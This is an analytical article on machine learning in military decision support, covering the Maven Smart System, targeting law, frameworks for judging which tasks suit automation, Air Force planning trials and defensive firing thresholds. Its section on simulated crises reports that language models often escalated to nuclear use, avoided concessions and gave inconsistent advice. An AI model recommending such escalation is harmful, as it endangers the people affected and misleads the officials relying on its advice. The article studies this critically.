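# Machine learning in military decision support: which tasks suit it, and what interpretability and trust require

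## Decision support in armed forces and where machine learning enters it

A military decision support system is software that analyses data and gives people assessments, predictions or recommendations that inform their decisions. Armed forces have used such software for decades. Since about 2017 they have been adding machine learning, in which programs learn their behaviour from examples instead of following instructions an engineer wrote. They use the resulting systems to sort drone video, warn of incoming aircraft, propose targets, manage supplies and draft plans. One of the best-documented systems is the Maven Smart System, which the American data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon.

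The Maven Smart System divides the work of a strike between software and people. The Pentagon has demonstrated most of the sequence in public, and *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes it. Suppose a drone is filming a road. A computer-vision model, which is software trained to recognise objects in images, labels a vehicle as a rocket launcher, and a yellow box appears round it on an analyst's screen. The analyst confirms or rejects the label. An officer who wants to attack the vehicle selects it, and an algorithm ranks the aircraft or guns within reach by time to strike, distance and fuel. The officer picks one, and the request goes up the chain of command. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), a study of how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the system, describes this approval step. Once a person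 approves, the software sends the target's details and the order to fire to the unit that will shoot, and drone video afterwards shows the result.

The software suggests that the object in the box is a launcher and that a particular weapon is best placed to hit it. People accept the label, choose the target and the weapon, and approve the attack. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, said in March 2026 that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot". This human role separates Maven, at least on paper, from an autonomous weapon system, which selects and engages targets without further human action after someone activates it. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, point out that including a person in the sequence does not guarantee the quality of that person's involvement.

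### Written rules and learned models

Nadibaidze and colleagues sort these systems by what they give the user. Descriptive systems collect data and display it, for example on a map of friendly positions. Predictive systems make estimates, such as whether a person belongs to an armed group, judging by that person's contacts. Prescriptive systems recommend a course of action. Maven does all three. Nadibaidze and colleagues are wary of the word "support" because it implies that the software helps, while in some cases the software seems to reduce the human role instead.

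Older military software ran on written rules. A program that works out how far an aircraft can fly applies a formula that anyone can check to the aircraft's fuel and speed. The Patriot and Aegis air defence systems, which the US deployed in the 1980s, contained "expert systems", large collections of if-then rules. One such rule might be that if an object is approaching above a certain speed and sends no friendly signal, the system treats it as hostile.

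A learned model is built from examples instead of a written rule. Engineers assemble thousands of images labelled with the right answers, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match those answers. This works for things nobody knows how to write rules for, such as what a launcher under a camouflage net looks like from above. However, nobody can read the rule off the trained model, and its behaviour depends on which examples were used. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gives the classic case of an image classifier trained on European or winter scenes and then used to find tanks in a desert. According to Probasco, soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps had a milder version of this problem when an algorithm's performance dropped after the weather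 changed, and they had to work with the developers to improve it.

Rule-based software differs from machine learning in that people write its rules, while a machine learning model learns its rules from data. People often say instead that rule-based software always gives the same output for the same input, but a trained image classifier with fixed parameters usually does too. The source of the rules also doesn't determine how much a system may do alone. Patriot and Aegis, which ran on written rules, could engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically once their operators had switched that mode on, whereas Maven contains learned models and does not act without a person.

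### The targeting cycle and the law

American doctrine defines a target as an entity or object that performs a function for the adversary and that a commander considers engaging. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) divides targeting into six phases.

1. The commander sets objectives, priorities and limits.
2. Staff study the adversary's forces and infrastructure, and subordinate commands nominate targets. Target nomination means putting forward a person, object or place as a possible target, before anyone approves an attack. The nominations feed a single prioritised list, which the commander or a delegate approves.
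3. Analysts compare the available weapons with each target.
4. The commander decides and assigns forces.
5. Units plan their missions and carry them out.
6. Analysts assess the results, which feed the next round.

Military lawyers advise on both the recommendations and the decisions. In the example above, the yellow box belongs to phase 2, and the ranking of weapons belongs to phases 3 and 4.

The cycle runs at two speeds. Deliberate targeting covers targets that staff know about in advance and can schedule. The standard planning time for air strikes is 72 hours. Dynamic targeting covers targets that appear during the current day's operations, and it compresses the work into finding the target, fixing its position, tracking it, choosing a response and engaging.

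Whoever plans or approves an attack has three duties under the law of armed conflict. The duty of **distinction** obliges the parties to a conflict to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants. This wording comes from Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, as reproduced in *Practice Relating to Rule 1* by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). Attackers may aim only at combatants and other fighters, civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, and military objectives. An object counts as a military objective only if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage. A warehouse can therefore be a lawful target while troops keep shells in it and stop being one after they leave.

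**Proportionality** applies even when the target is lawful. It forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians and their property would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck (2012), in *Proportionality in Attack (Rule 14)*, find that this is customary law, so it also binds states that never ratified the Protocol, including the United States. According to CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited research centre on cyber defence, the standard is how a reasonable commander would assess the information reasonably available at the time, without hindsight.

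The third duty is to take **precautions in attack**. The Swedish aid organisation Diakonia summarises the Protocol as requiring parties to take steps to spare civilians during operations and to protect civilians under their own control. An attacker must verify the target, choose weapons and timing that reduce the harm, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian.

Software can inform all three judgements, but its outputs rarely match the legal categories. For example, an image model can label an object "truck", but whether anyone may lawfully attack the truck depends on what it is for.

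A system that flags threats or targets can raise a **false alarm**, treating something harmless as hostile, or make a **miss**, treating something hostile as harmless. Detection models typically give each object a score, and someone sets the cut-off above which the system raises an alert. Suppose a hostile launcher scores 0.7 and a harmless fuel tanker scores 0.6. A cut-off of 0.5 flags both, causing a false alarm, while a cut-off of 0.8 flags neither, causing a miss. A cut-off of 0.65 flags only the launcher. If the tanker had scored 0.75, no cut-off would get both right, because any setting that flagged the launcher would also flag the tanker. When scores overlap like this, moving the cut-off reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and reducing both requires a better model or better data.

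People make these errors without machine learning. NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake in 1999, and a US aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz in 2015.

### What armed forces use it for

Public debate has concentrated on targeting, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco try to widen it in their July 2026 CSET study. They define AI decision support by six functions: taking in data of many kinds, generating information suited to each user, letting users build their own displays, automating steps in carrying out a decision, sharing its data with others, and connecting directly to existing military systems. Several of these need no machine learning. For example, a direct link to the artillery's command software mostly saves people from retyping.

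Maven began with sorting intelligence, the use with the clearest rationale. By 2019, US drones in the Middle East had gathered more than 4 million hours of video, according to Nadibaidze and colleagues. At 2,000 working hours a year, one analyst would need more than 2,000 years to watch it once. A model can count vehicles or flag the few minutes in which something moves, so analysts can spend their time on those minutes.

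For threat warning, the software reports potentially dangerous airborne objects and the units able to intercept them. Target nomination uses much the same detection technology for attack. Brigadier General John Cogbill of the 18th Airborne Corps described the process as taking in data, running machine learning on it to identify potential targets, and passing those digitally to a shooter (MeriTalk, 2024). Ukraine's Delta and Israel's Gospel and Lavender also support targeting.

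Logistics has quickly gained prominence because of the war that the United States began against Iran in 2026 under the name Operation Epic Fury. Vincent (2026) reports in *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* that technical staff working beside the operators of US Transportation Command prototyped dozens of apps during the war. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that the department is "really good" at tactical uses but not good at connecting its supply chain data, according to Harper (2026) in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*.

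The CSET study's two worked cases fit that diagnosis, though neither system exists. The first would keep artillery units supplied with ammunition. Units now report their stocks in a format that has a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate, and planners assemble the orders by hand. The proposed software would keep a draft order up to date for a commander to review and send. The second would speed up the 72-hour air planning cycle. Assigning aircraft and weapons to missions resembles scheduling parcel deliveries, for which companies have proven algorithms, and the study estimates that this step could take a few hours instead of 12 to 18. It does not expect software to reliably choose the right weapon for each target, and leaves that choice to experienced planners.

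Much of the expected benefit is better record-keeping. Air planners have kept target lists in spreadsheets and slides, with different copies at different headquarters. If new information moves a building from the target list to the no-strike list, a planner working from yesterday's copy may still send an aircraft to it. This kind of false alarm comes from an outdated list, not a classifier, and a shared database would prevent it. The study finds that the main obstacle in both cases is getting access to the data, much of which is in individual units' own files, rather than writing the software.

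### The Maven Smart System in late 2026

Maven grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. It puts drone video, satellite and radar imagery, signals intelligence, troop records and supply data on one map. Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and industry sources told CSIS that the number has since grown a good deal. Computer-vision models label objects in the imagery. Large language models answer analysts' questions, look for patterns across thousands of detections and suggest courses of action. Anthropic's Claude was the language model in use when CSIS described the system. In 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in a dispute over contract terms, and President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude within six months.

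The platform had some 20,000 users in May 2025 and about 50,000 in January 2026. By September it had over 100,000, James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, said at the conference that Harper covered. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) reports that on 1 October the Marine Corps opened accounts to authorised personnel at every level of the commands it covers. Adoption extends beyond targeting, and *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) lists logistics, force readiness and budgeting among the newer uses. Stanley also credited Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the Iran war, or about 340 a day, but that count does not show how many were the right targets.

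The most repeated figure is that 20 people now do the targeting work that took 2,000 in 2003. It comes from Probasco, who wrote in 2024 that the 18th Airborne Corps, with roughly 20 people in its targeting cell, had matched the performance of the time-critical targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000 staff. (Time-critical decisions lose their value unless made within seconds or minutes.) The evidence was interviews with unnamed soldiers, officials and contractors, plus one development exercise that the research team watched in June 2023. The comparison is therefore between a wartime headquarters and a cell in an exercise series that ends with live fire at practice targets. The passage gives no measure of performance, such as targets per hour or errors. The count of 20 also excludes everyone outside the cell, including the staff of at least 21 companies that worked on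 the software, and it is unclear whether the 2,000 was counted as narrowly.

The 2026 CSET study, which Probasco co-wrote, reports that 20 people in 2022 did work that "had required 2,000 personnel", a much stronger claim than the earlier one of matching a cell's performance in an exercise. But Cogbill, then the corps' deputy commander, gave the system a "C", according to AFCEA's *18th Airborne Corps’ 'Tricky' AI Journey*.

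Even if the saving is real, it is hard to tell how much of it comes from machine learning. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, recalled that analysts used to spend about 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it. Taken literally, those figures imply that eliminating the collection work would let the same people do about 33 times as much analysis, even without a model to label the data. By contrast, an anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency credited computer vision with a tenfold gain in targeting speed and language models with a further fivefold gain. Both sets of figures are interview remarks rather than measurements.

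Probasco reports that Army leaders want to go further and make a thousand decisions an hour to choose or dismiss a target. If a cell of 20 people split these decisions evenly, each person would have 72 seconds per decision, including any checks that the duty of precautions requires.

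## What makes a military task suitable for machine learning

How well a military task suits machine learning depends largely on what data exist for it and how clearly people can state its aim. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020) use economics to reach this conclusion in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, an essay for the Brookings Institution. They treat machine learning as a technology that lowers the price of one input to a decision, and examine how that affects the other inputs.

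### Prediction, data and judgement

Goldfarb and Lindsay divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. When an air force decides whether to replace an engine's fuel pump, the data are sensor readings and repair records. Prediction means filling in missing information, here the chance that the pump will soon fail. (Labelling an object in a drone image as a "launcher" is prediction in the same sense.) Judgement means deciding how much each possible outcome matters, and action means replacing the pump or leaving it.

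If a new pump costs $20,000 and a failure in flight would cost $1 million, replacing the pump saves money on average when the chance of failure is above 2 percent, because 2 percent of $1 million is $20,000. A model can estimate the chance of failure, but the two costs set the threshold. If a failure could also kill the crew, somebody has to decide how to count that risk.

The argument then runs as follows:

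1. Machine learning makes prediction cheaper and faster, and often better.
2. When a good becomes cheaper, whatever people use with it becomes more valuable, as cheap bread expands the market for butter. People use prediction together with data and judgement.
3. Predictions depend on relevant data. If the data are missing, biased or planted by an enemy, the predictions are useless or worse.
4. Acting on a prediction requires clear aims. If people can say precisely in advance what to do in each case, a machine can apply that one act of judgement thousands of times. If the right choice turns on the details, a person has to judge each case.
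5. A task therefore suits automation when its data are good and its aims are clear. War often offers neither, so military use of machine learning increases the need for human judgement.

The point about butter explains why armed forces might need more people with good judgement, but it does little to show which tasks suit machine learning. The conclusion about tasks rests on the claims about data and aims. *Prediction and Judgment*, a later journal article (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2022), again names data and aims as the two things that may be missing in war.

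Sorting tasks by both factors gives four groups, with Goldfarb and Lindsay's own examples:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear aims** | Machines have the advantage: logistics, administration | Automation is risky: targeting errors |
| **Difficult judgement** | People and machines work together: intelligence, planning | People have the advantage: strategy, command |

Tasks with a clear aim but poor data are risky because the machine can carry out a precise instruction on the wrong target. This group is the least intuitive, since a clear aim sounds like a safeguard. Goldfarb and Lindsay give the example of an autonomous weapon that fires on civilians or friendly troops after a false alarm.

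Real tasks don't always stay in one group. Logistics is the standard example of a task with plentiful data, yet it also includes the US artillery's unreliable ammunition reports. Goldfarb and Lindsay say that peacetime bureaucracy gives logistics its structure, so the same forecasting model may deserve less confidence once a war disrupts the records.

### Feedback, stability, deception and reversibility

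Prompt feedback on errors also affects whether a model can learn a task and whether anyone would notice that it had failed. Friedman (2025), in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, gives the example of a general who sees a 70 percent chance of winning a battle and then loses it. One battle can't show whether the general judged badly or was unlucky. The usual remedy is to check many forecasts together. If generals made 100 such forecasts and won only 50 of the battles, they were clearly too confident. This check is feasible for a maintenance depot, which can collect hundreds of results in a year, but not for nuclear crises, because no government will ever face hundreds of them.

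People suffer from missing feedback too. Friedman found that national security officials were about as overconfident as respondents on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Most national security bureaucracies don't systematically gather the data needed to find and correct such errors.

A stable environment also matters, because a model learns from the past. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, recall that models that had successfully predicted shopping, traffic and supply chains began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits. An image classifier trained on European scenes has the same problem in a desert. Engineers call this distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use.

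In war, an opponent can cause such a shift on purpose. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect that if AI becomes good at solving a problem, "a savvy adversary will attempt to change the problem", for instance by adopting new tactics or corrupting the data. Weather doesn't respond to a forecast, but an enemy who learns that a model looks for launchers on roads can move them into barns. Armed forces also hide their most valuable equipment most carefully, and it is often rare, so developers tend to have the fewest examples of the objects they most want to find.

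Finally, a task can tolerate a less accurate model if people can undo its mistakes. An analyst can delete a wrong label from a map, for example, so labeling maps can tolerate more errors than deciding on a strike, which nobody can reverse. Probasco and colleagues advise commanders to set criteria for using a system according to the risk. They also advise being ready to withdraw it when conditions change, although this only prevents further errors.

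### CSET's framework

Probasco and colleagues wrote their paper as a simplified guide for commanders deciding whether to use a system. They group their questions about the system under scope, data and human users, and CSET kept these headings in a 2025 report on the same subject.

Scope concerns what the system is for. Some tools do one narrow thing, such as working out what ground a sniper could see from a given point, and developers can test them thoroughly. Products built on large language models can attempt almost any request. Probasco and colleagues describe demonstrations of an all-purpose "battle buddy" that identifies enemy units, looks up facts, analyses intelligence, drafts plans and sends commands to a drone. Such a system is hard to test fully, and users are likely to try it on tasks that nobody has tested. Goldfarb and Lindsay's two factors don't capture this problem, because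 it comes from the product's breadth and would remain even if each task were suitable on its own.

The framework distinguishes the data available for predicting physical processes from the data available for predicting human behavior. A ballistic missile follows well-understood laws, so engineers can simulate thousands of flights and check the simulation against tests. Uprisings follow no such laws, and the historical record contains a few hundred examples at most. This distinction amends the four-way sorting, because a task with few real examples may still suit machine learning if simulation can supply good ones.

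The questions about users concern how they interpret the output. A screen might show "there is a 90% chance of an uprising", or it might show that unrest followed within a certain number of weeks in 90 percent of past cases with the same indicators. Probasco and colleagues prefer the second wording because it shows where the number comes from and doesn't present it as knowledge of the future.

The framework has no separate question about aims. A well-tested system with good data and skilled operators could pass all the framework's checks even if its users disagreed about what they wanted to achieve. Goldfarb and Lindsay's second factor is therefore worth keeping alongside the framework.

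### Six tasks compared

These conditions apply to individual tasks, and a single verdict on "military AI" would be nearly meaningless. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) makes this case across decision support, autonomous weapons, logistics, doctrine and office administration, arguing that a criticism of one type of system often doesn't apply to another. Even within intelligence work, systems differ widely. Palantir's MetaConstellation uses several kinds of model to combine satellite, radar and text data, while Clearview AI's product matches faces. Objections to how Clearview collected its photographs from the internet have little bearing on a model that counts trucks.

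Wood and colleagues classify systems and set aside the context in which people use them, though they accept that context usually matters more to whether a use is permissible. Suitability also has to be judged for each use of a system, because an image model that is good enough to help an analyst count vehicles may not be good enough to choose which vehicle to destroy.

Six tasks compare roughly as follows. The ratings are judgements based on the conditions above, and particular systems could do better or worse.

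| Task | Relevant data | Clear aim | Feedback on errors | Stability and deception | Can people undo a mistake? | Suitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine maintenance | Plentiful sensor and repair records | Yes: avoid failures at low cost | Days to months | Fairly stable; enemy has little influence | Usually, though a missed fault can cost an aircraft | High |
| Classifying an incoming missile | Few real attacks, but physics allows simulation | Yes, once commanders set the rules | Fast, but real cases are rare | Enemy can use decoys or new weapons | No, once a defender fires or holds fire too long | High within tested conditions |
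| Finding vehicles in satellite images | Plentiful for common types, scarce for hidden or rare ones | Yes | Fast for false alarms, poor for misses | Terrain and seasons vary; enemy uses camouflage | Yes, until someone acts on the label | High as an aid to analysts |
| Rating a person as a likely fighter | Indirect, with few confirmed answers | Disputed | Slow or absent | Behaviour changes; enemy can imitate civilians | No, if an attack follows | Low |
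| Drafting courses of action | Good on own forces, poor on the enemy | Partly, through the commander's stated intent | Fast on feasibility, slow on success | Enemy adapts | Yes, until someone carries out the plan | Moderate: drafts, with expert review |
| Advising on escalation | Very little | Disputed at the highest political level | Too few cases to learn from | Each crisis differs; opponents bluff | Often no | Low |

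Feedback can mislead when a model is used to find vehicles in images. An analyst who checks every box the model draws will soon learn how many are wrong, but won't learn how many vehicles the model missed unless somebody also searches a sample of the images by hand.

Drafting plans and advising on escalation both involve an opponent who reacts, and language models can produce fluent answers for both. Of the tasks discussed here, these are the two that researchers and armed forces have recently tested in large trials.

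### Trials of planning software

In the policy memo *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways report that software that gives commanders ranked courses of action is already operational. The most detailed public figures on such software's performance come from the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), a series of short experiments in Las Vegas. In each, companies and an in-house team built tools for one part of battle management, and the Air Force compared the results with those of crews working without the tools.

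For the second experiment, in 2025, seven teams had two weeks to write software that matches weapons to targets. CSET had doubted in its planners' study that software could do this reliably. *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, Henley's account for the service's public affairs staff, reports recommendations in under ten seconds, 30 times as many options as crews produced alone, and accuracy "on par with human performance". Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. A commander who spent 12 seconds on each would need an hour to read the options for a single problem, so most of that output has little value unless something else narrows it down.

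Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the project, was more guarded about quality in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). Staff took about 16 minutes to produce three courses of action, while the software took roughly eight seconds to produce ten, not all of which would have worked. The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather, and a reviewer needs expertise to catch them. The gain in useful plans per hour was therefore smaller than the 400-fold gain in raw speed.

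In the third experiment, the software outperformed American, Canadian and British operators at planning responses to problems that included air strikes, damaged bases and a drifting naval vessel. Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that the software needed less than a minute, while people typically took around 19 minutes. He also reports that 97 percent of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 percent of people's plans.

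This comparison sets the best of several tools against the typical human result. It would be fairer to compare the best tool with the best crew, or the average tool with the average crew, but Henley gives no average for the tools. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the project, added other caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers chose unfamiliar problems, put the crews under stress, and used unclassified stand-ins for real performance data. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing material, and the company behind the best tool reworked all of it into a form its software could read.

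That preparation fits Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument. People had stated the commander's intent, listed the weapons with their chances of success, and cleaned the data, which brought planning close to the kind of task that machines do best. The organisers also kept part of the real difficulty out of the simulation by having staff introduce weather by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. A plan that experts consider valid may still fail against an enemy who does something unexpected.

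Generating courses of action is one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model of producing an executable plan. If software handled all 13 steps and got each right 97 percent of the time, with independent errors, it would complete about 67 percent of plans without a mistake. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

The series continued with a larger experiment in May 2026. In *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test*, Host (2026) quotes Ohlund as saying that early data again showed much faster decisions, with the analysis still under way. In September, Henley (2026) described another two-week sprint, in which a member of the Space Force led the crew. There is now fairly strong evidence that software speeds up drafting, but the evidence that it produces better plans comes mostly from one tool in one experiment.

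### Language models in simulated crises

Nobody can score advice on escalation the way the Air Force scored its plans, so researchers have mostly studied how models behave. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) summarises early results that two teams published in 2024. Rivera's team ran wargames among invented countries and found that most models escalated, often suddenly and with no reliable pattern, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. Lamparth's team compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) quotes their finding that the models' responses "can be more aggressive" and that they shifted when the scenario changed.

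*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports 21 games, with 329 turns in total, in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ. Both sides moved at the same time. The models chose each action from a ladder of 30 options, from complete surrender to full nuclear war, and saw the options only as descriptions without numbers.

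Claude reached or passed tactical nuclear use on the escalation ladder in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. No model chose any of the eight options that involved some concession or surrender. Full nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lower, though still extreme, nuclear option, which a rule simulating accidents raised to the top of the ladder.

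Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 passed the tactical threshold in 17 percent of open-ended games but in every game with a time limit. Payne notes that only some scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference. The models were also playing leaders in a contest with winners and losers, rather than advising a government that would have to live with the result.

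Jensen and colleagues, from CSIS and the company Scale AI, used a format closer to advice. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. In those, a model had to recommend one of five options: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The team varied which country the model advised and whether the text stressed a threat to the state's survival. Eight models answered each of 9,514 prompts five times, with the options in random order, giving about 380,000 answers.

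Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 percent of its escalation answers. With nuclear threats included, the rate ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. Averaged over the models, this combined rate was 31 percent when they advised North Korea and 10 percent when they advised the United States. Some of that difference may be sensible, since states have different nuclear doctrines. Jensen and colleagues also cite a finding that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese.

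The models were also inconsistent. All five answers agreed on only 43 percent of escalation prompts, and on 24 percent a model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear recommendations. A staff officer who asked once couldn't tell that asking again might produce different advice. The tests used a setting that lets models vary their answers. A stricter setting would probably reduce the disagreement, but it wouldn't improve the advice. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often.

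Nuclear use occurred in most of Payne's games but in hardly any of Jensen and colleagues' answers, partly because one 2026 study counted whole games and the other counted individual answers. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns. A model with an independent 2 percent chance of choosing nuclear use on each turn would choose it at least once in about 28 percent of games of that length. Payne's rates are more than twice that. The rest of the gap may come from the models, the role-play, the reacting opponent or the deadlines, but the two studies don't provide enough evidence to separate these causes. Neither result is a good estimate of what a model would recommend in a real crisis. Together they suggest that the set-up strongly affects the advice, which is a serious weakness in a task where nobody can check the answer.

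### Whether stronger models have overtaken the argument

Goldfarb and Lindsay wrote in 2020, when they could describe nearly every impressive achievement of AI as a success in prediction. Language models have improved greatly since then, and there are already stronger models than the ones used in the crisis studies. A sceptic could reasonably say that the sorting of tasks is based on old technology.

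The sceptic is probably right about limits of skill. A better model, or more than two weeks of coding, should stop a tool from picking the wrong sensor for the weather. In the second DASH experiment, changing a single algorithm would have raised one tool's share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90 percent. Inconsistent answers to the same question may well decline too.

Data limits are harder to overcome, though stronger models do reduce them. A language model has learned from a vast amount of text, so it may handle a new situation without thousands of examples of it, as an experienced officer does. Goldfarb and Lindsay call tasks with sparse data a "human advantage," but that label also needs evidence that people do these tasks well, and Friedman's work on overconfident officials gives reason to doubt it. Still, neither a person nor a model can find a launcher in the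 images if it is inside a barn and no sensor has recorded it. Probasco and colleagues compare predicting some enemy moves to guessing an opponent's choice in rock, paper, scissors. Brenner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise*, expects AI to improve planning and short-term political forecasts, but lists gaps in collection, secrecy rules and enemy spoofing among the reasons it won't prevent strategic surprise. Governments could fix the secrecy problem themselves by sharing more data.

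Missing feedback also makes a model's advice hard to validate. Even if a new model gave excellent advice on nuclear crises, its developers would struggle to prove it, because they'd have almost no real outcomes to compare with the advice.

For routine matters, it seems plausible that a model could learn from past choices what a commander wants, and so predict the commander's judgements. If supply officers have ranked thousands of fuel requests, a model can learn their priorities and the officers can correct it. Decisions about nuclear threats leave no comparable record, and Jensen and colleagues decided against an answer key partly because even experts can disagree starkly. A stronger model might describe the likely consequences of each option better than any adviser, but somebody would still have to decide how much risk of nuclear war to accept for the sake of an ally, and people can disagree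 about that even when they agree on every forecast.

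## Defensive decisions made in seconds

The usual case for automating close defence starts from situations where few people would dispute what to do, such as a rocket falling towards a barracks. It rests on four premises. People react too slowly. The targets are objects, such as rockets and missiles, whose tracks resemble little else in the sky. The defended area is small, which limits where the system can do harm. And holding fire isn't a safe default, because people can die within seconds.

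In *Trust in the Machine*, a paper for the US Naval War College, Montgomery (2019) uses a fictional attack on the destroyer USS *Nitze* in the South China Sea to argue that human approval can be too slow. The ship's Aegis system can fire on its own, but for this peacetime patrol the crew have set it to wait for an operator's permission. When they sound the alarm, a salvo of supersonic missiles is less than five seconds away, and it hits the ship. An operator who needed ten seconds to read the screen and approve a shot would be too late.

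Montgomery blames policymakers for assuming that commanders have more time than they do. But the same paper warns that an accidental shot from an American ship could look to China like an attack and raise the risk of war. The setting that dooms the *Nitze* in the story would therefore be a sensible precaution on the many real patrols when no missile comes. The choice between the settings depends on how likely a false alarm and a miss are, and how much harm each would do.

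### The firing threshold

To make the comparison exact, let p be the probability that an object is hostile, L_false the loss from firing at a harmless object, and L_miss the loss from holding fire against a hostile one. Assume for now that a shot always works and that a correct decision causes no loss.

Firing is a mistake only if the object is harmless, so its expected loss is (1 − p) × L_false. Holding fire is a mistake only if the object is hostile, so its expected loss is p × L_miss. Firing is the better choice when

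(1 − p) × L_false < p × L_miss

and rearranging this gives the threshold:

p > L_false / (L_false + L_miss)

Two examples, with illustrative numbers, show how far the threshold can move. Suppose rockets are flying towards a base over a zone that the army has cleared of people and closed to aircraft. If a wasted shot counts as a loss of 1 and a rocket that gets through counts as a loss of 10, the threshold is 1/11, or about 0.09, so the defenders should fire at an object with only a 10 percent chance of being a rocket.

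Suppose an unidentified aircraft approaches a warship near a civil air route. Shooting down an airliner would kill 300 people, and a successful attack on the ship would kill 200. Firing leads to fewer expected deaths only if the probability that the aircraft is hostile is above 300/500, or 0.6. If the probability is 0.5, the expected deaths are 150 from firing and 100 from holding fire, so the crew should hold fire.

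The same sensor, with the same accuracy, could be suitable for automatic fire at the base but not on the ship. Whatever the formula's result, a commander is still legally required to do everything feasible to verify a target.

Interceptors sometimes miss. If a shot stops a hostile object with probability q, firing reduces the expected loss by only q × L_miss, and the threshold becomes L_false / (L_false + q × L_miss). With an interceptor that works half the time, the threshold for the rockets rises from 0.09 to about 0.17.

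The formula also leaves out the option of waiting. Suppose the warship's crew think the aircraft is 70 percent likely to be hostile. Firing would then kill 90 people on average and holding fire would kill 140, so firing is the better choice under the formula. But if one more minute of radio calls would settle the aircraft's identity, and a hostile aircraft had a 10 percent chance of attacking first, waiting would lead to 0.7 × 0.1 × 200, or 14, deaths on average. A real chance to check can therefore matter far more than the exact threshold, and the argument from speed applies only when the crew have no such chance.

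### Guns and rocket interceptors

The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on many US warships, fits the four premises well. It fires at missiles that have got past a ship's other defences, at ranges of around 1.5 kilometres. A missile just below the speed of sound crosses that distance in about five seconds. Israel's Iron Dome, which intercepts rockets, often has only a little more time, since towns beside Gaza get about 15 seconds of warning. Its software calculates where each rocket will land, so the defenders can ignore those heading for open ground.

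Neither system needs machine learning for its central task, because long-established equations can predict a rocket's path from its position and speed. The best examples of successful automation in defence are therefore mostly evidence about written rules. They support learned models only to the extent that a learned model would face an equally simple problem.

The premises can fail even here. In February 1991 the frigate USS *Jarrett* was sailing near the battleship USS *Missouri* in the Persian Gulf with its Phalanx gun in an automatic mode. The *Missouri* released chaff, a cloud of metallic strips that confuses radar, to protect itself from an Iraqi missile. The *Jarrett*'s gun fired at the chaff, and four rounds hit the *Missouri*. The defended area was small, but it had a friendly ship in it. L_false is almost zero for a wasted burst over empty water but much larger for one fired towards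 a crowded battleship, and the gun could not distinguish between the two situations.

### The *Vincennes* and the airliner

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes*, one of the first ships with the Aegis combat system, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The crew, who were fighting Iranian boats at the time, mistook the Airbus for an Iranian fighter. Intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend. Fourteen months earlier, an Iraqi jet had hit the frigate USS *Stark* with two missiles, killing 37 sailors, and the *Stark* had not fired back.

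The Navy had suffered a miss and then caused a false alarm in the same waters. If the losses are measured by those two death tolls, the threshold is 290/327, or about 0.89. A hit on the *Vincennes* might have killed many more than 37, which would lower the threshold, but the crew would still have needed to be fairly sure that the aircraft was hostile before firing.

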